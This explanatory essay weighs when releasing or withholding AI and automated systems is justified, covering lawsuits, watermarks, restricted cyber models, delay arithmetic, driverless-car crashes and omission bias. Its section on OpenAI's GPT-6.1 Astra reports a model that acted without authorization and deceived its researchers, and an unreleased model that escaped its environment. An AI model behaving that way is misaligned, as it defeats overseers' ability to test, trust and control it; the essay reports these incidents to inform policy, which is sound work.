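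In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she is right, OpenAI has much less of an excuse than in the Raine case, because it knew which user was dangerous and who was in danger, and suspending one account takes almost no effort.

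Many of the private suits are now proceeding together in California. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight states filed their own suits on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so their number is weak evidence that the allegations are true.

Some safeguards protect people who aren't users. A text watermark is a slight statistical pattern in a chatbot's choice of words that readers can't notice but software designed for it can detect. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a survey for the company, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI said that people could defeat the watermark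 by having another model reword the text, and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT.

A teacher could reasonably complain that OpenAI sells a chatbot that writes students' essays but withholds the watermark that would help identify them. The fact that some students could evade the watermark is a weak reason to withhold it, because many cheat to save effort and may not bother. The risk of false accusations is a better reason for caution. If the detector flagged one honest essay in a thousand, a university marking 50,000 honest essays a year would wrongly suspect 50 of them. And if cheats moved to another chatbot, OpenAI would lose customers without protecting anybody, which is an argument for requiring every company to use watermarks. Negligence law offers teachers little help, since it mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage.

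### Whether anyone has to release a new system

The law seldom requires anyone to rescue a stranger, so it does not generally require a company to release a useful invention. Legal pressure mostly discourages release. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could be liable if it released a model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal used it to make a destructive computer worm. But if a company kept the same model in the laboratory, a victim whose computers it could have protected would have little chance of winning a lawsuit.

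A developer has a moral duty to release a safer system only if it has a special reason to, such as having made a promise or helped create the danger. OpenAI began as a non-profit that pledged to make AI benefit all of humanity. That pledge is too broad to give anyone a claim to a particular system, but it weakens the argument that the company may withhold a system because it owns it. The duty is clearer for a company whose models already help criminals break into computers. It owes more to the people who defend those computers than a company that has never sold such a model does.

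A strong case for releasing a system may not justify releasing it to everyone. Models that find flaws in software are an example, because intruders can exploit the same flaws that maintainers need to find and repair. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public but, under Project Glasswing, gave access for defensive work to large partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was meant to be broader, giving access to thousands of individual defenders who had verified their identity.

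Critics complained that Anthropic's list favoured large organisations and made smaller ones wait. Others doubted that the restriction achieved much. The security firm Aisle reported that small public models could recognise several of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. But finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the work, so Aisle's result doesn't show that the public models were as useful to an intruder as the restricted one.

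The company can give defenders much of the benefit without giving them the model. Once it knows of a flaw in a hospital's scanner software, it can tell the manufacturer privately and allow time for a repair. This is an easy rescue because it requires little of the company and doesn't help intruders. A company that kept quiet would therefore share the blame for a later break-in.

Deciding how many organisations should have the model itself is harder. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of letting criminals get hold of it. The chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. But restricting access too tightly is also dangerous if criminals will soon have something as good. Suppose there are 1,000 known flaws, the chosen organisations repair 100 a week, and criminals will have an equally capable model in eight weeks, when 200 flaws will remain. If a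 few more organisations could raise the rate to 150 a week, all the flaws would be repaired in under seven weeks.

So the company should give access first to those who would contribute most to the repairs, such as volunteers who maintain widely used free software, even if they can't pay. It should also keep reviewing the restriction. Once defenders have repaired most of the flaws, or comparable models are available to everyone, the company can no longer cite the risk from intruders as a reason to withhold the model.

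### Whether these duties reward not looking

Blaming developers for safeguards they have built but not used may seem to reward those who never build any. A company that never looks for suicidal users, for example, has no flagged messages for a lawyer to find. Similarly, a government that would be blamed for not using its guided bombs has an incentive not to buy them. Ramakrishnan thinks liability already discourages AI developers from investigating risks, because their records can help prove that a product caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Controlled access can also count against developers, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs of a criminal's use, whereas if he downloaded the model, his victims may never learn which one he used.

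Suppose a company thinks there is a one in five chance that its chatbot has a fault that will do $20 million of harm. A $1 million study would find the fault, and repairing it would cost $5 million. On average, the study and any repair would cost $2 million and prevent $4 million of harm, so the company ought to do the study. But if a court would hold it liable for an undiscovered fault only one time in ten, skipping the study would cost the company an average of $400,000. The study saves the company money only if the chance of being held liable is above one in two. Letting companies ignore the faults they find would not solve the problem, because a study protects nobody unless the company acts on it.

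Developers also have a duty to investigate safer designs. Negligence covers what a company should have known, and a reasonable alternative design need not be one the company built, so a family suing a developer can point to a rival's safeguard. This argument is weaker if the whole industry avoids investigating, because then nobody has the evidence that a safer design was practicable.

A safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise people who meet certain conditions, could also help. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for accidentally breaking the rules if they promptly report the breach to a scheme run by NASA. A law could similarly spare AI developers punitive damages if they tested to an agreed standard, disclosed what they found and fixed it by a deadline. Injured people should still be able to claim compensation. The law should require the fix because otherwise a company could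 report a dangerous chatbot, keep selling it and still be protected. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution about shielding developers who merely comply with regulations, since the rules can fall behind the technology.

Ramakrishnan doubts that changing the liability rules would be enough. Even if developers had to pay for harm regardless of fault, they would still have reasons not to gather evidence that their products cause it. He wants the government or independent experts to make sure that every developer investigates risks before release, so that none can gain an advantage by remaining ignorant.

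If a company had to give away any wholly new system it invented, it would have less reason to invent one, and testing rules would not remove that disincentive. But a duty to release a system need not be a duty to supply it free. The laboratory across the road could charge hospitals for its mammogram tool. If the price covered its costs and a reasonable profit, the duty to offer the tool would give the laboratory little reason not to build the next one.

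## When waiting is justified

A laboratory might want to test its mammogram tool for another six months before selling it. The delay will harm some women's health if the tool works, but it will protect others if the tool has a serious fault that the tests would reveal. The laboratory has to estimate both effects before it can say that waiting is reasonable.

### What a wait costs and what it gains

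Delay allows harm that the withheld system would have prevented. If the system works, this harm equals the amount it would prevent per year times the length of the wait. The opposite danger is premature deployment, which means putting a system into use before anyone could reasonably have found its serious faults. Waiting reduces that danger only if the system has a hidden fault and the wait reveals it, so the expected gain from waiting is the chance of a fault, times the chance that the wait reveals it, times the extra harm the fault would do before somebody withdrew the system.

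Suppose an ambulance service has software that listens to emergency calls and recognises cardiac arrests sooner than the call handlers do. If it works, it will prevent 200 deaths a year. The engineers want to test it for six more months. They think there is a 5% chance that it has a serious hidden fault, and an 80% chance that the tests would find one. There is a 95% chance that the software works, in which case 100 people will die during the wait who could have lived, so the wait costs 95 expected deaths. If the fault would cause X extra deaths, the wait saves 0.05 × 0.8 × X, or 0.04X. It pays only if

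0.04X > 95,

so the fault would have to kill more than 2,375 people.

Few faults in a system like this would do so much damage. If the faulty software caused 50 extra deaths a week, the service would have to use it for about 48 weeks to reach 2,375, and somebody would surely notice before then. But whether waiting is justified depends heavily on the chance of a fault. If that chance were 20%, a fault would have to kill more than 500 people to justify the wait, and if it were 1%, more than 12,375. Anyone who wants to delay can pick a chance high enough to justify it, so the engineers should explain where their 5% comes from, for example by showing how often similar software had serious faults at the same stage.

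Some faults do harm that takes years to show. A screening tool that overlooked one kind of slow-growing cancer might cause ten extra deaths a week for five years, or 2,600 in all, before anyone made the connection. Six more months of testing would probably miss such a fault too, so even that many deaths may not justify a wait. If the chance of finding it were 10% instead of 80%, the fault would have to kill 19,000 people to justify the wait. Releasing the tool and following the patients closely for years would be more useful.

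### Withdrawal and limited release

An ambulance service that adopts an AI system risks much less if it can go back to its human call handlers within an hour than if it has dismissed half of them. Keeping the old system ready often has fewer drawbacks than waiting, because it limits the harm from every fault, including those the tests would have missed.

The service could also use the software in a tenth of the country for six months before using it everywhere. During those months, the software would prevent 10 deaths instead of 100, and a fault would do a tenth of the harm. Real calls may expose faults that tests don't, so suppose the chance of finding a fault in time rises to 95%. The table gives the expected deaths under each policy, counting both the people the software could have saved and the people a fault would kill.

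| Deaths the fault would cause if released everywhere | Release everywhere now | Wait six months | Start with a tenth of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 100 | 89 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 125 | 108 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 295 | 236 |

Immediate release is best if the worst likely fault is mild. If it is severe, starting small is better than immediate release or waiting, but only because real use reveals more than testing does. If real use revealed no more than testing, starting small would result in about 131 expected deaths for the fault that kills 3,000, slightly more than waiting. The service could improve the result by starting where the call handlers now miss the most cardiac arrests.

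In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Limiting access this way reduces the number of people a fault can affect. But a few carefully chosen customers may use a model so differently from everyone else that their good experience is weak evidence that it would work well for the public.

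### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated the harm from delaying driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, across 500 possible futures.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, people can buy autonomous cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first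 scenario.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% policy saved more lives in the long term in every future tested, and in the short term in nearly all of them.

These results depend on the inputs Kalra and Groves chose. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user supplies how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, because the model does not predict either. The user also supplies the growth in traffic, the progress of ordinary cars, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they have. Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.

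The model's most important assumption is that the cars really are 10% safer when they go on sale. This rules out hidden faults that waiting might reveal, so the results were always likely to favour early release. In TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra admitted that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate a given level of safety. A regulator who allows cars that appear to be 10% safer will sometimes allow cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. The model also leaves out the risk that hackers could use every car of one make as a weapon on the same day.

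Kalra and Groves also assumed that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Without that assumption, there would be less reason to sell them early, because they save few lives at first and nearly all the benefit of starting early comes from reaching the later years sooner. If 37,000 people a year die on the roads, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer prevent about 185 deaths a year. Once they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they prevent more than 26,000.

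Deploying early can therefore defeat its own purpose if it provokes a backlash. Losing one year at the end would outweigh all the lives the cars saved in their first decade or two. Groves warned that a public unprepared for deaths might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right threshold for deployment was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Other critics object to counting only total deaths. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that cyclist deaths might rise even as the total fell. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 are children killed on crossings near schools by speeding cars that have run a red light. He thinks people would be right to object. He would require a car to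 pass several separate tests, including one that it not greatly increase the risk to any group of road users, but would not delay it to improve a result that was already good enough. As with the school buses in Austin, the fault would justify keeping the cars away from schools, but hardly off every road.

Neither of RAND's two futures has happened. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, making them far safer than the 10% policy required, but by the first half of 2026 they were driving only about one in every 15,000 American miles. Waymo achieved this safety record with a small fleet in a few cities, so driverless cars did not have to be in general use to become much safer than people. Waymo did need years of carrying passengers on public streets, which a rule demanding near perfection first would have prevented.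 Its history is better evidence for starting small than for either of the policies Kalra and Groves compared.

### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, four months after RAND published its report, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had designed the system to leave hard braking in emergencies to the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking.

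Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed the woman.

Uber could have protected her in March without any new software, and waiting six months might not have brought the same improvements, since they came partly from reviews that Uber carried out because of the crash. It could have left Volvo's braking on, which it later did by changing the frequency of its own radar. It could have kept two people in each car, as it had until the previous autumn, when it went down to one so that it could run more cars. It could also have watched more of the recordings from inside the cars, since it had already caught 18 operators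 breaking its phone rules. Waiting longer to sell rides would not have addressed these omissions, because they occurred during testing.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was already carrying passengers by 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car could not avoid her. According to an analysis Cruise later published, the car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of stopping, and dragged her about 20 feet.

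More testing might not have revealed this fault, because only a very unusual accident exposed it. Cruise updated the software and issued a recall the next month. It lost its California permits mainly because of what it told officials. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff played a video of the accident, or tried to, and did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably stopped officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that anyone had intended to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards them.

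Cruise then suspended all driving nationwide, and Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise. Its stated reasons were long development times, high costs and growing competition (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). The accident must have made all three worse, but we can't know whether Cruise would have survived without it.

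Neither accident halted driverless cars for 20 years. Waymo kept operating and carried passengers who might otherwise have used Cruise. When several companies offer similar systems, a backlash may mostly hurt the company that caused it. If only one company made the ambulance service's software, a scandal could end its use altogether. Twelve years without the software would mean 2,400 more deaths, which is just enough to justify the six-month wait, even without counting anyone the fault killed directly.

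### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model before any customer had used it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also more inclined to act without authorization. It had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

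Uber and Cruise learned of their faults after someone was hurt, whereas OpenAI had already found this one in testing, so it did not need to estimate how likely a hidden fault was or how likely it was to be discovered. Customers also lost little by waiting. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so they lost only the difference between the two models, and in November the company announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Some customers could presumably have put a more persistent model to good use, but a model that deceives its testers also undermines their other evidence that it is safe.

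Delaying a model's release does not protect people from what it does inside the company. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its closed environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and Uber's car was on a test drive, so delaying release would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore has separate safeguards for research, staff use and customer use.

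### Harm that nobody can undo

The ambulance service can always switch its software off. But some people fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could escape control and kill everyone, and nobody could withdraw it then. How long it is worth waiting to reduce that risk depends mostly on whose lives one counts.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. If people could one day settle other galaxies, every second of delay would lose at least 10^14 potential lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million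 years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now and reaches a very different answer. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die of something if medicine does not improve. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and most diseases. If p is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it gives them an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%.

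Even by this reckoning, waiting can be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, so a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn more from testing the real system than from guessing about it beforehand, and the pause should end once they stop learning much. If future generations count too, the pause should continue as long as each additional year reduces the risk by even one part in a billion.

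The 97% figure is very hard to accept. The same calculation would approve killing 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. The figure also depends on how many years superintelligence adds to people's lives. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. And a few companies would be taking this risk for eight billion people who, unlike a surgical patient, have not agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, has as much to gain from a cure for ageing as most people, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for rushing abhorrent because he thinks rushing endangers his chance of reaching 65. Bostrom acknowledges in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out the aim of minimising extinction risk, and that a full judgement would need to include other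 factors.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The growth is worth the risk until people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, and they start by valuing it at six times. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should stop using the AI after 40 years, when they are about 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster than that as they grow richer, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of around 4%.

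A fairly technical assumption about how much people enjoy wealth changes the acceptable risk of extinction from 33% to 4%. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer, because they are then risking life for more life, not just more wealth. His simplest example, like Bostrom's later paper, counts only a fixed group of people who both enjoy the benefits and face the danger, so it gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent.

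The people who decide when to deploy may count even fewer lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk. An ageing executive who hopes for a cure has a personal reason to launch early that a ten-year-old does not share. This is a good reason not to let the company that built the system decide how long to wait.

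### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much shorter wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law requiring leading developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers would also have to accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories.

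A wait of 60 to 90 days is defensible whether or not one counts future generations. Between 10 and 15 million people die in that time, but very few of those deaths can be attributed to the wait, because the next model would not have cured everything immediately. Even if it would have, at a 20% risk of catastrophe, people now alive would benefit from a 90-day wait that reduced the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. The wait also applies only to using the model to build its successor.

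It is less certain that 90 days would reveal anything. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow. Officials would need to agree on their tests before the model was ready, or they would spend the 90 days designing them. A wait by one company also achieves little if its rivals don't wait, which is why Amodei wants a law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Suspicion is reasonable when a leading company asks for rules that its smaller competitors may find harder to follow, but this rule would slow Anthropic too.

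### What makes a wait defensible

Someone who holds back a safer system should be able to say what failure they fear. "We need to be sure" is too vague for any test to settle. If the fear is that call-handling software may not understand callers with strong accents, engineers know what to look for and everyone else knows what would count as an answer. Being specific may also show that the fear concerns only some callers, in which case the service can use the software for the rest.

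Someone must also be looking for the answer during the wait. In the ambulance example, waiting was worth considering because the tests had an 80% chance of finding a fault. If nobody tests the software during the six months, that chance is zero, and the delay leads to 95 expected deaths without revealing anything about the software. A service that waits for another country's trial has a stronger case, provided the trial is under way and will report on the fault the service is worried about.

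An end date matters because repeating a wait becomes harder to justify. If the engineers test for six months and find nothing, the chance that the software has a hidden fault falls from 5% to about 1%. A second six-month wait with equally good tests would result in about 99 expected deaths, and would be worthwhile only if the fault would kill more than 11,875 people. The engineers may extend the wait if they have learned something new and alarming, but not just because they are still nervous.

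When nobody can predict how long the work will take, a developer can set a condition instead of a date. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training its most advanced models only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". This is better than an open-ended pause, but OpenAI itself decides when the condition is met. The promise would be stronger if the company named the safeguards and let an outsider confirm that they worked.

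A system can often do some good during the wait without doing much harm. In 2025 Ruth Dale's hospital could have defended a decision to wait for the MASAI trial's results on interval cancers. While it waited, it could have run the tool on each new scan after two radiologists had read it, and asked a third to look again at the few scans with the highest risk scores. The first two readings would have stayed independent of the tool, the hospital would have learned how the tool performed on its own patients, and a third radiologist might have looked again at Dale's scan in March.

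## Why deploying is blamed more than withholding

If Ruth Dale's hospital had replaced one of its radiologists with the AI tool, and the tool had missed her cancer, her family would have had an obvious target for their anger. As it was, the hospital left the tool off, and they learned that it could have helped only because someone later ran it on her scan. Even people who know about both kinds of mistake often find the first kind worse. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. (The word "bias" assumes that the difference is unjustified, which many philosophers would dispute.)

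### Vaccines, salad dressing and brain damage

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran the best-known experiment in 1990. They asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Baron and Ritov (1994) recall in *Reference points and omission bias* that most subjects would vaccinate their child only if the vaccine killed well under 9 in 10,000. The highest risk these subjects would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept none. But a parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 leaves the child with the flu's higher risk of 10 in 10,000.

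The subjects' reluctance fell sharply when they were told that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. So part of the objection seems to be that the vaccine kills a child who would otherwise have lived. People can make the same complaint about a driverless car that hits a pedestrian whom a human driver would have missed.

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012), a reprint of the study, mentions that people became even more reluctant when they heard that the deaths would come from a "risk group", although the overall risk was the same and no test could tell them whether their own child was in the group. That information gave them no reason to change their decision. People could likewise become more reluctant to use a diagnostic tool when they hear that it fails on certain unidentified patients, even if they already knew how often it fails.

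Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested whether people still prefer omissions when the motives are equally bad. In their main story, John, an amateur tennis player, is about to play Ivan Lendl, who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne; in another, Lendl orders the dressing himself and John, hoping he will be ill, says nothing. Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse.

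Someone who speaks up may seem to want the harm more than someone who stays quiet. So in a second version, John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still thought recommending the dressing was worse, and none thought staying silent was worse. That is a smaller share than before, though other details had changed too.

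The students who showed the bias in the first version mostly explained it by causation. They said that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke, and one wrote that by staying silent "he just lets it grow". This probably matters a good deal for AI. A driverless car is the obvious cause of death when it runs someone over, but when a hospital leaves a tool off and a patient dies of cancer, the cancer is an obvious cause and people pay less attention to the hospital's decision.

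Another of their experiments is closer to the choice a hospital director faces. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Subjects imagined themselves as the doctor and rated each option from −100 to 100. On average, they gave treatment 53 and doing nothing −38. When the researchers swapped the two risks, subjects gave doing nothing 63 and treatment −52. They therefore slightly preferred inaction, but most still chose the less risky option. They favoured the riskier inaction in 13% of comparisons and the riskier treatment in 2%.

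The bias was much weaker in this study than in the vaccine study, perhaps because the subjects saw both risks side by side and had to rate both options. Officials and jurors seldom get such a clear comparison.

### How strong the effect is

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubted that the vaccine experiments had shown any general reluctance to vaccinate. They questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine were equally risky. They also found that the measures used in earlier studies could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not. How much people expected to regret a bad outcome predicted their choices, and this led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

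Baron and Ritov answered with new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004). Omission bias still appeared with better methods, although some people had the opposite bias and preferred to act. Omission bias seemed to depend mostly on whether someone caused the harm directly, and less on whether they acted. Baron and Ritov argued that it is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it. That seems right for public decisions, since a minority of angry voters can frighten an official.

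Some evidence also comes from real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias in hypothetical cases were more likely to resist the vaccine. *Nudging Immunity* describes a similar finding about adults who turned down a free flu vaccine. Neither result proves that the bias caused the refusals, because someone who already distrusts vaccines may not believe the risks stated in a hypothetical case.

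*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, someone judging an act will be harsher than someone else judging the matching omission about 62% of the time. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had preferred to publish positive results. However, FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful repeat of the tennis story experiment with 313 people.

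The meta-analysis also found a larger effect on blame than on decisions. People may choose the less harmful option themselves and still condemn someone else for choosing it if it goes wrong. *The omission strategy* argues that people choose omissions partly because they expect others to condemn them less than if they had acted. If so, a director who would gladly have an AI tool read her own mammogram might still leave it switched off at work, where she has to answer for the result.

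### How much safer than people a driverless car must be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans what share of the average driver's accidents a self-driving car would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer, the level at which RAND's model supported allowing the cars on the road.

Distrust of machines explains only part of this. Half of the 1,745 respondents answered questions about human ride-hailing drivers instead, and at the 10% level there was no clear difference. More people would accept a human than a machine only when both were much safer than average. A larger reason seems to be that people overrate their own driving. The typical respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Anyone who believes that will see a car that avoids half of all accidents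 as less safe than their own driving.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent used a less direct method in South Korea and China. They asked people whether each of a series of risks was acceptable, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Some people judged the risks for human drivers and others for self-driving cars. For the same share of people to accept the risk of death, it had to be 5.5 times lower for self-driving cars than for human drivers in South Korea, and 4.7 times lower in China. The Chinese figure comes from an earlier survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, a larger reduction than either injury ratio requires, though nobody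 can yet say the same about deaths.

Writing these answers into law would be a mistake. Half of the South Koreans would accept no more than one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, when the real figure was 8.5. A regulator who applied that limit would have to ban human driving as well. People tolerate the roads they have because they are used to them and need them, and they may come to feel the same about driverless cars. In a further experiment, 292 Chinese students were less willing to accept the risks of a self-driving car than those of an equally safe taxi driver, because they trusted the car less rather than feared it more. A good safety record could presumably increase that trust.

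But self-driving cars will have accidents while they build that record. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon points out that cars only slightly safer than the average driver would have many accidents, which the media would cover. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) discusses overreaction to such accidents as one of three obstacles.

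However, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a person and an automated system shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the person more. After Uber's test car killed a woman in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat, not the company. A company that keeps a human in the car may therefore avoid some of the blame for its machine, even if the human doesn't make the car safer.

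### What mock jurors think of doctors and AI

If omission bias governed malpractice cases, jurors would be hardest on doctors who did something unusual because a computer recommended it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

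Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). A higher rating means less blame.

| What the doctor did | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
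| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

The two middle rows compare a doctor who gave five times the normal dose on a computer's advice with one who ignored the advice and gave the normal dose. In 2020, the doctor who followed the advice was rated slightly better. By 2023, there was no real difference between the ratings in either country. German doctors, who advise the courts there as experts, also rated the two decisions about equally.

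One explanation is that people blame departures from normal practice, and the story presented the AI system as a normal part of the hospital. Baron and Ritov had found a preference for the status quo separate from the preference for doing nothing. If this explanation is right, the public may excuse hospitals for leaving AI off until most hospitals use it, and then start to blame them.

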